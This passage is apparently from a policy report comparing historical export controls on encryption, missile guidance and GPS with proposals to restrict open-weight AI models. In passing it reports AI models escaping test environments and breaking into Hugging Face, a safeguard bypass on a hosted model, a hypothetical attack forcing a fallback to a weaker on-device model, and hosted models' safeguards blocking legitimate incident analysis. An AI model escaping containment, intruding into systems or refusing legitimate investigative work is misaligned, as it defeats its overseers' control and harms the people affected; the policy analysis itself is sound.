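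The new rules were even looser for published source code. Anyone could post it online without a review if they emailed the government the web address or a copy by the time of posting and did not charge a fee or royalty for products made with it. People who later used the code did not have to notify anyone, and foreign products built from it needed no review. Posting code where anyone might download it did not count as knowingly exporting it to a banned country. In March 2021 the Commerce Department dropped the email requirement for public source code that uses standard cryptography, but kept it for non-standard methods.

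The government continued to supervise products without public source code more closely. In June 2002, for example, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2002), the renamed export office, let companies sell mass-market products with keys above 64 bits to most countries without a licence, but only after a 30-day review. The government had stopped trying to keep strong encryption from foreign customers, but it still wanted to know what companies sold.

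### Export-grade encryption in 2015

Web servers and browsers had to work across borders, so the protocol that secures web connections included "export-grade" settings that met the old limits. Many servers still accepted these settings long after 2000. Two attacks disclosed in 2015 let an outsider force a connection to use them.

Both attacks exploited the 512-bit cap on public keys. A 512-bit key is much weaker than its length suggests, because an attacker can solve a mathematical problem instead of trying every possible key. For RSA, a common type of public key, the problem is to find the two prime numbers whose product is part of the key. Researchers first did this publicly for a 512-bit RSA key in 1999, and by 2015 it took hours on rented computers.

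The first attack, FREAK, worked like this:

1. A browser asks a website for a normal RSA connection.
2. An attacker who controls part of the network changes the request to ask for an export-grade one.
3. The server sends back a 512-bit key with its genuine signature.
4. Because of a bug, the browser accepts the weak key even though it never asked for one.
5. The attacker, who has already cracked the key, can now impersonate the website and read or change what the user sends.

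The attacker could crack the key in advance because many servers reused the same one for days. In March 2015, 37% of servers with browser-trusted certificates still offered export-grade RSA, according to slides from OSSIR (2015), a French computer security association. The vulnerable sites included those of the NSA and the bank HSBC. After the disclosure, the share fell to 6.5%.

The other attack, Logjam, exploited a flaw in the protocol rather than a browser bug. *Imperfect Forward Secrecy* (Adrian, Bhargavan and colleagues, 2019) describes the attack, which targeted a different way of agreeing on keys, called Diffie-Hellman, that relies on a large prime number. The server signed its weak key but not the fact that it was using export-grade settings, so an attacker could pass the key off as a normal one. The hard part of the calculation depended only on the prime, and 82% of vulnerable servers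 used the same one. After a week of preparation for that prime, the researchers could break an individual connection in about 70 seconds. Of the million most popular websites with secure connections, 8.4% were open to the attack. The main browsers responded by rejecting such short keys.

These figures count exposed sites, not people who were attacked. Programmers who left obsolete settings in place for 15 years are also partly to blame. But the settings existed only because of the export controls, and Adrian and colleagues note that the designers meant the short keys to be breakable only by the NSA. After two decades of better mathematics and faster computers, university researchers could break them too. People in any country could have been victims, including Americans whose browsers would never have selected weak encryption.

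### Did the controls work?

The best argument for the controls is that they probably achieved their official purpose, which was delay. From 1992 until late 1996, foreign customers generally got 40-bit keys in American mass-market software, and limits on most products lasted until 2000. Netscape, for example, offered a 128-bit browser at home and a 40-bit one abroad. Businesses and governments around the world were first moving online during these years, so foreign messages probably stayed readable for longer than they otherwise would have. Many servers still accepted export-grade keys in 2015, which suggests that the weak settings had spread widely.

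Intelligence agencies very likely benefited from the controls. They could gain intelligence without every target using weak encryption, and many officials, companies and criminals would have used whatever encryption came with their software. Nobody outside government can say how much the agencies benefited, because the evidence is secret. Clinton's order kept even the facts about foreign competitors out of public and judicial review.

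Critics can point out that the people with the most to hide had the strongest reason to look for better encryption, and PGP was free. A foreign army could design its own ciphers. The controls therefore most affected ordinary customers who accepted the default encryption and the companies that sold to them. The National Research Council concluded in 1996 that American policy should promote widespread use of cryptography because so much business and government depended on protecting information.

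On the public evidence, the controls delayed finished commercial products but failed to stop source code from spreading. Whether the delay justified the harm the controls caused depends on intelligence gains that remain secret. That harm was also greater than officials could have known, since it included security flaws that appeared 15 years after they lifted the main restrictions.

### The parallel with small models

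Foreign customers in the 1990s mostly wanted connections that nobody else could read, as American customers did. Export controls steered them towards the less secure product. A rule that restricted large open-weight models but not small ones could similarly steer well-meaning users towards the less reliable models.

A law firm might be unable to send client files to an outside company but have a server powerful enough to run a large open model. If a safety rule keeps that model off the market, the firm may settle for a small one. In the law-of-war test, the large open Qwen3.5 model stayed within about twice as many legal limits as a small model from the same family. If legal work showed a similar gap, the rule would make good-faith failures more common at a firm trying to obey the law.

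This argument is strongest against an outright ban on large open weights. The EU's threshold imposes duties without banning anything, so it would steer users only if those duties led developers to stop or delay publishing large models. Even a ban would change little for the café owner with only a phone, because her phone cannot run a model with hundreds of billions of parameters and she could still use a hosted one.

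The argument also assumes that small models comply least. A 40-bit key is easier to search than a 128-bit one in every use, but whether a small model complies less depends on the task and the model family. The law firm would need evidence from legal work to show that a size limit had made it worse off.

### Where the comparison breaks down

Strong encryption mainly protects the person who uses it. Criminals can also use it to hide what they do, as the White House warned in 1996, but they must still do the work themselves. A more capable model can do part of that work, such as writing a fraudster's messages or finding a weakness in a company's network. Defenders of a limit on large open weights can therefore accept more failures in good-faith use in exchange for less misuse. Supporters of strong encryption did not face such a direct trade-off, because the long keys that hid criminals' messages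 also protected everyone else from criminals.

The other major difference is that anyone can calculate how many keys a cipher has, while a model's compliance has to be measured. The State Department could check an encryption program with one piece of test data because there was a single correct output. A request for a tenancy letter has no single correct answer, and a test of one build of a model may be a poor guide to another build compressed with a different tool. Key length does not reveal every weakness in encryption either, since FREAK depended on a software bug. Still, a regulator who raised the limit from 40 bits to 56 knew that a full search would take 65,536 times as much work, whereas nobody can calculate how much doubling a model's parameter count will improve its compliance with the law.

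Some AI products may have a weakness similar to the export-grade flaws. A product could use a large hosted model when it is online and switch to a small one on the device when the connection fails. An attacker could then force the switch by blocking the connection, much as FREAK forced a browser to use a weak key. This risk is hypothetical, but a developer could reduce it by testing the small model on the same tasks as the large one or by disabling sensitive tasks while the device is offline.

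The encryption rules also exempted some products from the 40-bit limit based on their purpose. According to the National Research Council, companies could export encryption of any strength in products meant only for banking, and the limit did not cover products that only checked identities or detected tampering. These exemptions let banks protect payments while the general limit stayed in place. They worked best for products that were hard to put to another use. Open weights are easy to adapt, so a similar exemption for a language model would have to depend on the finished product and the company responsible for it.

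## What did controls on missile guidance and satellite navigation achieve?

International missile controls helped to end or delay several ballistic missile programmes, but did much less to limit slow drones built from commercial parts. Controls on missile parts also led to an exemption that depended on the finished product. From 2004 the United States treated a small gyroscope chip as a munition if a company sold it separately, but as a civilian part if it was inside an airliner's standby cockpit instrument.

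### The 300 km and 500 kg benchmark

Seven governments, including the United States, Japan and West Germany, set up the Missile Technology Control Regime in 1987 to slow the spread of missiles that could carry nuclear weapons. It is a voluntary group of supplier countries, not a treaty. The members agree on a common list of controlled items, and each enforces it through its own export licences. The regime has 35 members, according to WorldECR's *Ringing the changes*, and China is not one of them.

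The group's current list is MTCR's *Equipment, Software and Technology Annex* (2024). The EU still relied on this list when it last updated its own controls, according to the *Summary of 2025 amendments to Annex I to Regulation (EU) 2021/821* (2025). Category I, the more sensitive part of the list, covers complete rockets and drones that can carry at least 500 kg, roughly the weight of a simple nuclear warhead, for at least 300 km. It also covers their main subsystems. Members are expected to refuse almost all Category I exports. Category II covers other equipment and materials. Most of these have other uses, and members have more freedom to export them, according to the group's handbook (MTCR, 2017).

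A manufacturer could try to stay below the benchmark by advertising a heavy warhead and a short range. Members therefore have to consider whether a customer could trade payload for range. In the late 1980s, for example, Iraq roughly doubled the 300 km range of its Soviet Scud missiles by fitting lighter warheads and longer fuel tanks.

A guidance set works out a missile's position and speed and sends commands to correct its path. It falls into Category I if it is usable in such a missile and its error is no more than 3.33% of the range:

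0.0333 × 300 km ≈ 10 km

The error here is the radius of a circle around the target within which half of the payloads land. A guidance set can therefore be in Category I even if half the payloads it guides miss by more than 9 km. That accuracy would be useless for hitting an airfield with ordinary explosives, but the regime's founders were worried about nuclear weapons.

Navigation parts have separate entries in Category II, with much tighter limits. A gyroscope, which measures rotation, is listed if it is usable in a long-range missile and its reading drifts by less than half a degree per hour. At that rate, it would be off by about 0.017 degrees after a two-minute guided flight, which would shift the impact point about 90 m sideways at a range of 300 km. A gyroscope that drifted 100 times faster would shift it by about 9 km. If there were no other errors, a gyroscope far too inaccurate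 to be listed could therefore still go into a guidance set accurate enough for Category I. Controlling the assembled set covers such gyroscopes when they are used for guidance, without restricting every cheap one.

### Satellite receivers that stop working at speed

A satellite-navigation receiver calculates its position from timed radio signals, so its errors do not build up over a flight as a gyroscope's do. Governments wanted companies to sell receivers to sailors and drivers without helping anyone steer a ballistic missile, so they limited the conditions in which a receiver could work.

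For years the US munitions list covered receivers that worked above 60,000 feet (about 18 km) and at 1,000 knots (514 metres per second) or more, as Inside GNSS's *U.S. Eases Export Regulations for GPS Receivers* describes. The missile regime has its own limit, which covers receivers designed or modified for use in the air that work above 600 metres per second. An airliner flies at about 250. The speed a ballistic missile needs follows from the range R and the acceleration due to gravity g, ignoring air resistance and the curve of the Earth:

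v = √(gR) = √(9.8 × 300,000) ≈ 1,700 metres per second

The limit therefore separates airliners from ballistic missiles comfortably, and a tester can check it exactly.

Manufacturers often enforced the limits in firmware, the software built into a device. Inventek Systems' *What does the GPS firmware do with the acceleration / speed* explains that the company's receiver works out its location, then checks its speed and altitude to determine whether to report that location. The company changed the upper limits for high-altitude flights.

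A language model's refusal can work similarly, by withholding something the model can produce. The limits on receivers could also block harmless uses. In *GPS limits* (2020), a discussion on an amateur satellite mailing list, Phil Karn complained that some manufacturers cut off the signal only when a receiver exceeded both the speed and altitude limits, while others did so when it exceeded either. The stricter version could cut off a scientific balloon drifting slowly at 25 km.

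The firmware limits became easier to avoid as receivers became cheap and people published open designs. Karn pointed to an open GPS receiver inside a hobbyist radio. A user who can edit the software that calculates position can delete the limit. Export rules also do not stop anyone from building a receiver at home.

The US government dropped the 60,000-foot and 1,000-knot entry from its munitions list in November 2014 and moved many receivers to the Commerce Department's more lenient list. In *U.S. Export Controls on GPS/GNSS Equipment*, Kim (2022) shows that the limit of 600 metres per second remains for receivers designed for use in the air, while typical commercial receivers are lightly controlled. The munitions list still covers receivers that decrypt military signals or work with advanced anti-jamming antennas. These features are harder to copy because they need secret keys or special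 hardware.

The speed limits probably made it harder to use an off-the-shelf receiver in a missile. There is little public evidence that they stopped any government that could already build the rocket. Such a government could probably also write its own receiver software.

### The gyroscope chip in the airliner

The QRS-11 is a gyroscope chip about an inch across. It contains a vibrating quartz fork, and turning the chip pushes the fork's prongs slightly sideways, which shows how fast the chip is turning. The Maverick, an American air-to-ground missile, used the chip in its guidance system. In July 1993 the State Department decided that the chip was inherently military, so companies needed a munitions licence to export it.

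Boeing also sold airliners with the chip in their flight instruments. Boeing shipped 94 of these jets abroad without licences between 2000 and 2003, according to The Seattle Times' *Boeing pays $15 million fine* (2006). Nineteen went to China, to which US law bans munitions exports. In the State Department's view, the chip made both the instrument and the whole airliner military items, according to the law firm Gibson Dunn (2006). This is known as the "see-through" rule, because officials look through the product to the part inside. More than 80% of the chips reportedly went into commercial products.

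Boeing argued that an enemy could get a chip costing less than $2,000 more easily than by buying a $60 million jet and taking apart its flight box. The objection was reasonable, but a licensing system cannot work if exporters decide for themselves when it applies. Boeing's lawyers had advised that the State Department had no jurisdiction, so the company kept exporting after the department told it to stop.

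In autumn 2003 two 737s could go to China only because President Bush signed a last-minute waiver. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Licensing Jurisdiction for QRS11 Micromachined Angular Rate Sensors* (2004) then moved the chip to the Commerce Department's list if it was part of a civil aircraft's standby instrument (the backup for the main displays) or if a company exported it solely for that use. The bureau's *Expanded Licensing Jurisdiction for QRS11 Micromachined Angular Rate Sensors* (2007) extended the exception to primary instruments and, for another version of the chip, to automatic flight controls.

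| Item exported | Before 2004 | From February 2004 | From November 2007 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bare chip for any other use | Munition | Munition | Munition |
| Bare chip solely for a civil standby instrument | Munition | Commerce licence needed, except for Canada | Unchanged |
| Airliner with the chip in its standby instrument | Munition | Civil item, under anti-terrorism controls | Unchanged |
| Airliner with the chip in its primary instrument | Munition | Munition | Civil item, under anti-terrorism controls |

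Before 2004 the rule applied to the chip wherever it went. The new rule depended on what the chip was part of and what the exporter meant to do with it, which makes it an early configuration rule. To guard against abuse, the State Department decided case by case which sensors qualified, and the technology for making the chip stayed on the munitions list. A foreign-built airliner containing the chip also remained subject to US export rules, however small its share of American parts.

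Boeing still paid $15 million in 2006 over the earlier exports, one of the largest penalties under the arms export law, and agreed to two years of oversight by an outside official. The charges included unlicensed exports and false statements. Goodrich and L-3 Communications settled related allegations for $7 million, according to Learn Export Compliance.

The new rule was soon outdated because it covered only standby instruments, and manufacturers had started using the chip in primary ones. The State Department widened its exemption in June 2007, but Export Law Blog's *DDTC Still Can’t Find Its Way With Inertial Navigational Chips* pointed out that this had no effect until the Commerce Department changed its own rule, which took another five months. The government removed the special controls on the chip at the end of 2016. In the Federal Register (2016), officials wrote that they did not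 believe the revised munitions list covered any of these sensors.

The missile regime itself would not have caused this dispute, because it already let members export listed navigation equipment as part of a manned aircraft, ship or land vehicle. The US munitions list had no such general exception.

### Which missile programmes slowed down?

The regime's best-known success is the end of the Condor II, a missile with a planned range of about 1,000 km. Argentina, Egypt and Iraq worked on it in the 1980s and relied on European companies for much of the technology. The project collapsed around 1990, after supplier governments tightened their controls and the United States put pressure on Argentina and Egypt. Argentina joined the regime in 1993. South Africa gave up its large rocket programme and joined in 1995.

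The controls also delayed a civilian programme. In 1993, under American pressure, Russia dropped a plan to teach India to make cryogenic rocket engines, which burn extremely cold liquid fuel. Russia still sold India some finished engines, but India did not launch a satellite with its own cryogenic engine until 2014. These engines are much better suited to launching satellites than to weapons, because the fuel is hard to store in a missile that must be ready to fire. Meanwhile, India developed long-range missiles with other engines.

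Countries that could buy from outside the group had less trouble. North Korea sold missile technology to Iran and Pakistan in the 1990s, and both based medium-range missiles on a North Korean design. China supplied Pakistan with shorter-range missiles.

The regime's effect is difficult to separate from the effects of sanctions, diplomacy and shortages of money. Argentina, for example, was in an economic crisis when the Condor project ended. The controls most likely delayed programmes that needed many parts from member countries and had no other supplier.

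### Drones built from commercial parts

The Shahed-136 is an Iranian attack drone that Russia has used against Ukraine since 2022. Investigators found many ordinary commercial electronics in its wreckage, including some from American and European companies. Much smaller attack drones often consist almost entirely of hobby parts. The table's figures for both drones are approximate.

| | Payload | Range | Speed |
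|---|---|---|---|
| Category I benchmark | 500 kg | 300 km | None |
| Limit for airborne satellite receivers | None | None | 600 metres per second |
| Shahed-136 | 50 kg | Over 1,000 km | 50 metres per second |
| Small attack quadcopter | 1 to 3 kg | 10 to 20 km | 30 to 40 metres per second |

The Shahed carries a tenth of the Category I payload threshold and flies at less than a tenth of the receiver speed limit. At that speed, a cheap receiver works as normally in a drone as it does in a delivery van. The regime lists drones with a range of at least 300 km in Category II even if they carry less than the Category I payload, but it restrains only exports by its members. Iran is not a member, and although Russia is, the regime does not stop it from buying drones or building its own.

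Small quadcopters are far below all these limits. Islamic State fighters dropped grenades from modified hobby drones during the battle for Mosul in 2016 and 2017, and both sides in Ukraine now use small attack drones in huge numbers. Most of their parts have ordinary uses, so a ban strict enough to stop these weapons would affect photographers, farmers and rescue teams.

In fairness to the regime, it was designed to stop missiles carrying weapons of mass destruction, and a 2 kg grenade is a different problem. But member governments have also loosened the rules to sell more drones. In 2020 the United States decided to treat drones slower than 800 km/h as Category II, even if they exceeded the payload and range benchmark. CPM Defence Network's *Die USA wollen die Drohnen-Exporte stärken* (August 2026) reported that the United States wanted to increase drone exports.

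China makes most of the world's small civilian drones, so its export rules may matter more for these weapons than the regime does. Under rules that took effect on 18 November 2026, exporters need a licence for specified drones, engines and autopilots, according to Xinhua's *China optimizes, adjusts export control measures for some drone-related items* (2026). Chen (2026), in *China updates UAV export controls covering 3-hour endurance*, reports that the changes tighten controls on some higher-risk items and simplify exports of products now common in civilian use. Chinese experts told Chen that officials would increasingly need to look at who is buying and why. It is too early to know whether the new rules will keep parts out of weapons.

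### Controlling what a buyer will do

The US government reached a similar conclusion about thermal cameras, which detect heat and can work in the dark. In 2015 and 2016 it considered extending its military export controls to cameras that take only nine pictures a second. Companies objected that these were often cheap consumer goods, and one said it knew of no military product that used them. Officials replied that they knew of foreign military products that did.

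The final rule required exporters to get a licence for these cameras if they knew, or officials told them, that the buyer was a military user or that the camera would go into a military product. This kind of end-use rule can cover a cheap part without stopping ordinary sales, but it depends on the seller knowing something about the customer. Kim notes that even exporters of the least restricted goods have to check for banned buyers and uses.

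### From guidance hardware to model weights

Each missile needs its own gyroscope, which someone has to make, ship and install. If customs officers stop nine smuggled gyroscopes out of ten, the buyer can build only a tenth as many missiles. Blocking nine out of ten downloads of a 2 GB model is less effective, because the one person who gets it can copy it for the other nine. The missile regime also covers the specialised machines that test and calibrate gyroscopes, which gives governments another way to slow production, but copying a model requires no special machines.

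The chip exemption also relied on the extreme expense of taking a chip out of an airliner. The missile regime has a similar rule for its most sensitive items. A system containing one of them is itself Category I unless the item cannot be separated, removed or duplicated. Model weights can always be duplicated, and anyone can download an open model without extracting it from a product. An exemption for approved products would therefore do nothing to keep the model away from criminals.

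Such an exemption could still help with good-faith failures, where the concern is how the product behaves. The QRS-11 rule shows that a government can treat identical components differently depending on the product they are built into, and that someone has to keep the list of products up to date.

The wording of such a rule matters as much as its threshold. The missile list uses three terms to describe how closely a part is tied to a weapon. An item "usable in" a missile needs no special adaptation. One "designed or modified" for a missile has properties that suit it to that purpose but may have other uses, while one "specially designed" for a missile has no other use. If the same terms were applied to AI, "usable in" would cover almost every open language model, and "specially designed" would cover almost none. "Designed or modified" could cover a general model that a company had retrained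 to select targets, but not the original model.

Governments can also still control the finished weapon. A drone that uses a small model needs an airframe, motors and explosives, and an army usually buys it from a company that knows what it is for. Small models complied with only about a third of the applicable limits in the law-of-war test, so the army has good reason to require tests of the complete drone in its procurement standards. These controls would not stop a militia that builds drones from hobby parts and downloads the model for free.

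## Should open weights be restricted, and can export law still reach them?

Export law can still affect who gets the chips to train a model, and perhaps whether an American developer may publish it, but it has little effect on weights once anyone can download them. In June 2026, a letter from the US Commerce Department led Anthropic to switch off two hosted models for all customers worldwide, but a letter could not switch off a 2 GB model already on people's phones. Whether governments should restrict open weights at all is a separate dispute, mostly about the misuse of large models close to the frontier.

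### The case for openness

Most of the American technology industry opposes restrictions. Nvidia, Meta, Google, Amazon and OpenAI signed Microsoft's open letter of 24 July, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), but Anthropic did not. Microsoft says more than 270 companies and organisations have signed.

The letter's main argument is about competition. If many firms can adapt and host the same model, none of them can charge much for it, and unhappy customers can take the weights to another supplier. The signatories want organisations to use frontier models only for the hardest problems and efficient, specialised models for everything else, which is in effect a case for small models. Many signatories would profit from this, since Nvidia sells chips to whoever runs the models and cloud companies rent out the servers.

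Dean Ball, head of strategic futures at OpenAI, which itself signed the letter, has called open weights "inherently decelerationist" because they discourage investment. A company that spends billions of dollars on a model earns less if a rival soon gives away one that is nearly as good. Ball also expects a world of open weights to end with the state providing AI as public infrastructure. Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) replies that he misunderstands how markets create value. Companies have kept investing heavily in frontier models while good open ones were available. This counts against a strong version of Ball's claim, though investors might behave differently if open models caught up completely.

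A recent incident illustrates the privacy argument well. In July, OpenAI models escaped from a test and broke into Hugging Face, the main site for sharing open models. *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* (Uren, 2026) reports that when Hugging Face tried to analyse the attack with hosted models, their safeguards blocked the work because they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. Hugging Face instead ran GLM 5.2, an open model from the Chinese company Zhipu (also called Z.ai), on its own hardware. The model processed more than 17,000 recorded events in hours, and no sensitive data was sent to anyone.

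A small model offers the same protection to a doctor who has only a laptop. But keeping data on the device does not stop the model from copying a patient's name into a summary the doctor then sends out. Qwen3.5-4B did badly on tests of this kind of leak.

Open weights also protect users from foreign governments. According to an essay in Lawfare, after the June order the Japanese company Sakana advertised a model with "frontier capability without the risk of export controls", and the American defence contractor Palantir advised customers to use open weights to control their own fate. *Model Panic*, from the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank in Washington, predicts that developers in Jakarta, São Paulo or Nairobi will not commit to technology that American officials can turn off, and will choose Chinese models instead. A country that downloads a model can keep using it indefinitely,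 but it still depends on a foreign developer for the next version.

### The case for review or restriction

Few prominent critics want to ban open weights as a class. Even MacCarthy, who wants the government's safety review to cover open models, calls a general ban a terrible idea. He points out that Kimi K3, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot, escaped from its test environment, though it didn't break into anyone else's system. He would require any model sold in the United States to pass the review, and he thinks this would also give American negotiators something to offer China in talks on AI safety.

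The Republican chairmen of two House committees are more worried about where models come from. In November 2026 the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party published a joint report on American companies' use of Chinese open models. The chairmen compare these models to Huawei network equipment, which small American carriers bought because it was cheap and worked well. Congress later had to fund a $5 billion programme to remove it. A model may be easier to replace than a radio on a tower but harder to find, because companies can adapt it, rename it and build it into other products without disclosing its origin.

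According to Smalley (2026) in *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*, the report makes 12 recommendations, including keeping Chinese models out of federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, listing the AI components in each product, and building American open models as an alternative. The chairmen therefore object to dependence on China more than to openness.

However, a model's country of origin is a poor guide to how well it complies with norms. Alibaba's Qwen3.5-4B complied with slightly more legal limits in the law-of-war test than the small models from Microsoft and Meta. A contractor who replaced Qwen with one of those models would remove the risk of hidden Chinese influence, but might get a model that breaks more rules.

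The best argument for restricting a release is that nobody can take the weights back once they are published, whereas a developer who waits six months can still publish. The essay *Responsibility follows control* favours openness but accepts this point. It would let governments block a release only if safeguards in products and rules on their use could not prevent a serious danger in time. This is a strict test, and it requires officials to judge how much danger one more model would add.

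### What one more model adds

The marginal-risk test asks how much harm a release would add to what people can already do:

marginal risk = expected harm with the release − expected harm without it

If a fraudster can already download thirty models that write convincing fake bank messages, another adds little risk, but the first model that helps an amateur break into a power company could add a great deal. The test also counts tools other than AI, so instructions that anyone can find in a library do not count against a model that repeats them.

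In July 2024 the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), which advises the US president on telecommunications policy, applied this test to open weights. It found too little evidence either to justify restrictions or to rule them out in future. It recommended that the government collect evidence, set thresholds for concern and prepare to act if models crossed them. The executive order that commissioned the report defined the relevant models as having at least tens of billions of parameters, so phone-sized models were outside the report's scope.

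The test has a weakness when many developers release models one after another, because each release becomes part of the baseline for the next. If ten releases each make a crime 5% easier than it was before that release, each looks negligible, but together they make it 63% easier. A regulator can avoid this by also comparing each model with what was available on a fixed date.

The R Street Institute similarly asks whether restricting one provider of hosted models controls a capability or only makes it less convenient to use. In April 2026 Anthropic limited its Mythos model to selected organisations because it was so good at finding security flaws. R Street reports that within weeks two security firms, Vidoc and Aisle, got comparable results by running several older open models in parallel on the same code. This suggests that restricting Mythos did not contain the capability. But the firms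 were searching code in which Mythos had already found flaws, which may be easier than finding them first. Supporters of restrictions could also cite the result, because it suggests that published models were more useful to attackers than people had assumed.

### What has changed since 2024

Open models have moved much closer to the frontier. Uren reports that in July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute found the leading ones were four to seven months behind. According to the House Homeland Security Committee, an American developer found in September that Zhipu's newest open model could build complete cyberattack tools about as well as Anthropic's Mythos Preview. Five months earlier, Anthropic had considered Mythos Preview too dangerous for general release. The chairmen also cite break-ins at South Korean banks in which the attacker reportedly used a Chinese hacking tool powered by a DeepSeek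 model. That case is weaker evidence of marginal risk, because the attacker might have succeeded with another model or with none.

These changes have opposite effects on the test. The first open model to reach a dangerous ability now adds more risk than any release did in 2024. But once a Chinese company has published such a model, an American company adds little risk by publishing an equally capable one. Restricting only American developers would therefore prevent the least harm where Chinese models are already ahead.

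One more 4-billion-parameter model probably adds little misuse risk. Dozens are already available, and a criminal with a credit card can rent a server and run a much larger open model. The main exceptions are uses that cannot rely on a connection, such as a drone under jamming, where the best model that fits on the device limits what the system can do.

### Why export rules leave published weights alone

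The Export Administration Regulations govern American exports of goods, software and technology that have both civilian and military uses. They exclude most software and technology that is "published", meaning available to the public without restrictions on passing it on. The rules therefore don't normally apply to model weights posted for anyone to download and share. Weights under a licence that limits redistribution may not qualify for this exclusion, even if they are free to download.

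In its last days in office in January 2025, the Biden administration created the first export control on model weights, under the classification number 4E091. It covered closed models trained with more than 10^26 operations and required a licence to send their weights to any country, according to Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework*. *The Open Weight Paradox* recounts that the Commerce Department exempted open weights because it judged that the benefits of publishing them outweighed the risks at the time. In *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, Reddie (2026) gives the more practical reason that nobody can contain weights after publication.

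The rule also exempted closed models less powerful than the best open ones. This was a version of the marginal-risk test, because blocking the export of a model would achieve little if foreigners could already download a stronger one.

The control never took practical effect. In May 2025 the Trump administration announced it would not enforce the rule, and on 19 November 2026 it formally removed 4E091, as Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains. The export control list no longer has an entry specifically for model weights, open or closed. Even without its exemption, the control would not have covered phone-sized models, which are far below its threshold.

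Commerce could still narrow the exclusion for published material. It has done this for files that a machine can use directly to make gun parts, which remain under export control even after someone posts them online. A similar exception for dangerous model weights would let officials require a licence before publication. It would not help with copies already in circulation, and opponents would probably challenge it in court.

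### The order that switched off two hosted models

The June 2026 order tested how far export law reaches when a model's weights are unpublished. On 12 June the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to give any foreign national, inside or outside the United States, access to its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models. According to Reddie, officials had learned from an Amazon researcher that a way round Fable 5's safeguards might help people carry out cyberattacks. Anthropic replied that the same method affected models that had been on the market for months. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) explains that Anthropic turned both models off for everyone because it could not check every user's nationality in real time.

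Commerce used an "is informed" letter, a confidential notice to one company that a particular export now needs a licence. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* doubts that the law supported the letter. The regulation cited in the letter concerns military-intelligence users from certain countries, including Russia, China and Venezuela, but the letter covered every foreign national.

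The harder question is whether answering a prompt exports anything. American law treats giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export to that person's country, but only if there is a "release" of the technology. A user of a hosted model sees its answers but never its weights. The Commerce Department could respond that a foreign company can send enough prompts to distil a copy of the model. The essay counters that programmers can sometimes reconstruct source code from a finished program, yet the rules do not count giving a foreigner the finished program as this kind of export.

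An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued, arguing that the order exceeded the government's powers. Mayer Brown (2026) warned that if Commerce could regulate remote access in this way, the precedent might affect any company selling AI through the cloud. On 26 June, Commerce let a list of trusted organisations use Mythos 5 again. Four days later, Anthropic restored worldwide access to Fable 5, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick confirmed that the department had relaxed the controls (Fortune, 2026). The reversal did not settle whether access to a model is an export.

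Commerce would have a stronger legal argument against an open developer that has not yet published its weights than it had against Anthropic. Giving someone the weights transfers the technology itself, which mostly removes the doubt about whether a release occurred. An "is informed" letter could probably stop an American company from privately sending unpublished weights to a foreign partner. It is less clear that the letter could stop the company from publishing them to everyone, because publication itself takes the weights outside the regulations.

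### Chokepoints after publication

Khawam argues that developers lose control of weights once they publish them, but that export controls can still work at the right chokepoints, the few places a technology has to pass through. How well a chokepoint works depends heavily on the model's size. The table compares a 1-trillion-parameter model with a 4-billion-parameter one, both stored at 4 bits, at points where officials or commentators have proposed controls.

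| Point of control | 1 trillion parameters (500 GB) | 4 billion parameters (2 GB) |
|---|---|---|
| Chips and rented computing for training | Can delay developers who lack their own chips | Little effect, because training needs few chips |
| Download sites | Slows most users, since the file is awkward to pass on | Stops casual users, but the file fits on a cheap memory stick |
| Cloud companies that run the model | Stops users who have no suitable servers | No effect on people who run it on their own device |
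| Government buyers | Can refuse the model | Can refuse the model |

The first row reflects current American policy. In November 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) began requiring a licence to export advanced chips to overseas data centres that rent large amounts of computing to companies based in China and certain other countries. The requirement starts at 12 million units of processing performance. Nvidia's H100, a common training chip, counts for about 15,800 units, so a data centre could supply roughly 760 of them without triggering the requirement. At 40% of their peak speed, 760 H100s would train the 4-billion-parameter example in about two weeks, but would need more than a year to train a model at the EU's threshold of 10^25 operations. The rule may slow frontier developers, but it leaves enough computing to train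 small models.

The middle rows come from MacCarthy, who rejects the common objection that a ban would stop only honest companies while criminals downloaded the weights anyway. He argues that most people get models from sites like Hugging Face or run them on servers from Amazon, Google or Microsoft, all of which US law can reach, so a ban would drive an outlawed model underground and make it unattractive to ordinary users. His argument is persuasive for very large models, which need expensive hardware, but much weaker for phone-sized models, which people can run without a cloud company and share directly with friends.

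### Sanctions and China's own limits

The United States could also act against the Chinese companies that publish models. In July 2026 a White House official accused Moonshot of copying American models by distilling them on a large scale, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that sanctions and the Entity List were both options. American companies need a licence to send controlled goods or technology to foreign organisations on the Entity List. In September, *Open-Weight Diplomacy* (Sharma, 2026) said that the administration was reportedly considering such listings after Moonshot published Kimi K3's weights.

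Adding Moonshot to the Entity List would make it harder for the company to buy American technology, but would not by itself stop Americans from downloading its models. Zhipu was already on the list when it published the model that the House chairmen describe as a cybersecurity threat. Treasury sanctions can go further by forbidding most dealings with a company. They would most affect the paid services that Chinese companies sell around their free weights, and Sharma sees those services as the real source of dependence. But the main sanctions law exempts "informational materials". The Harvard Law Review essay notes that someone has already argued in court that Fable 5 and its outputs qualify, and the argument might be at least as strong for free weights.

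The House chairmen and R Street both mention reports that China is considering limits on foreign access to its most advanced models. Uren finds this plausible because he doubts the Chinese government will stay comfortable with companies releasing powerful hacking tools whose safeguards are easy to remove. Such limits could slow the spread of new capabilities more than any American rule, since so many leading open models are Chinese. They would not affect models that people have already downloaded, and limits aimed at the most advanced models would probably not cover small ones.

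### Are weights speech?

Any American rule requiring permission to publish weights would face a First Amendment challenge. In the encryption cases of the 1990s, such as *Bernstein*, judges protected source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. People don't read a list of four billion weights for that purpose. Rozenshtein (2024), in *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights*, argues that weights work mainly as instructions for a machine. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) similarly concludes that the First Amendment probably protects a model's algorithms but not its weights.

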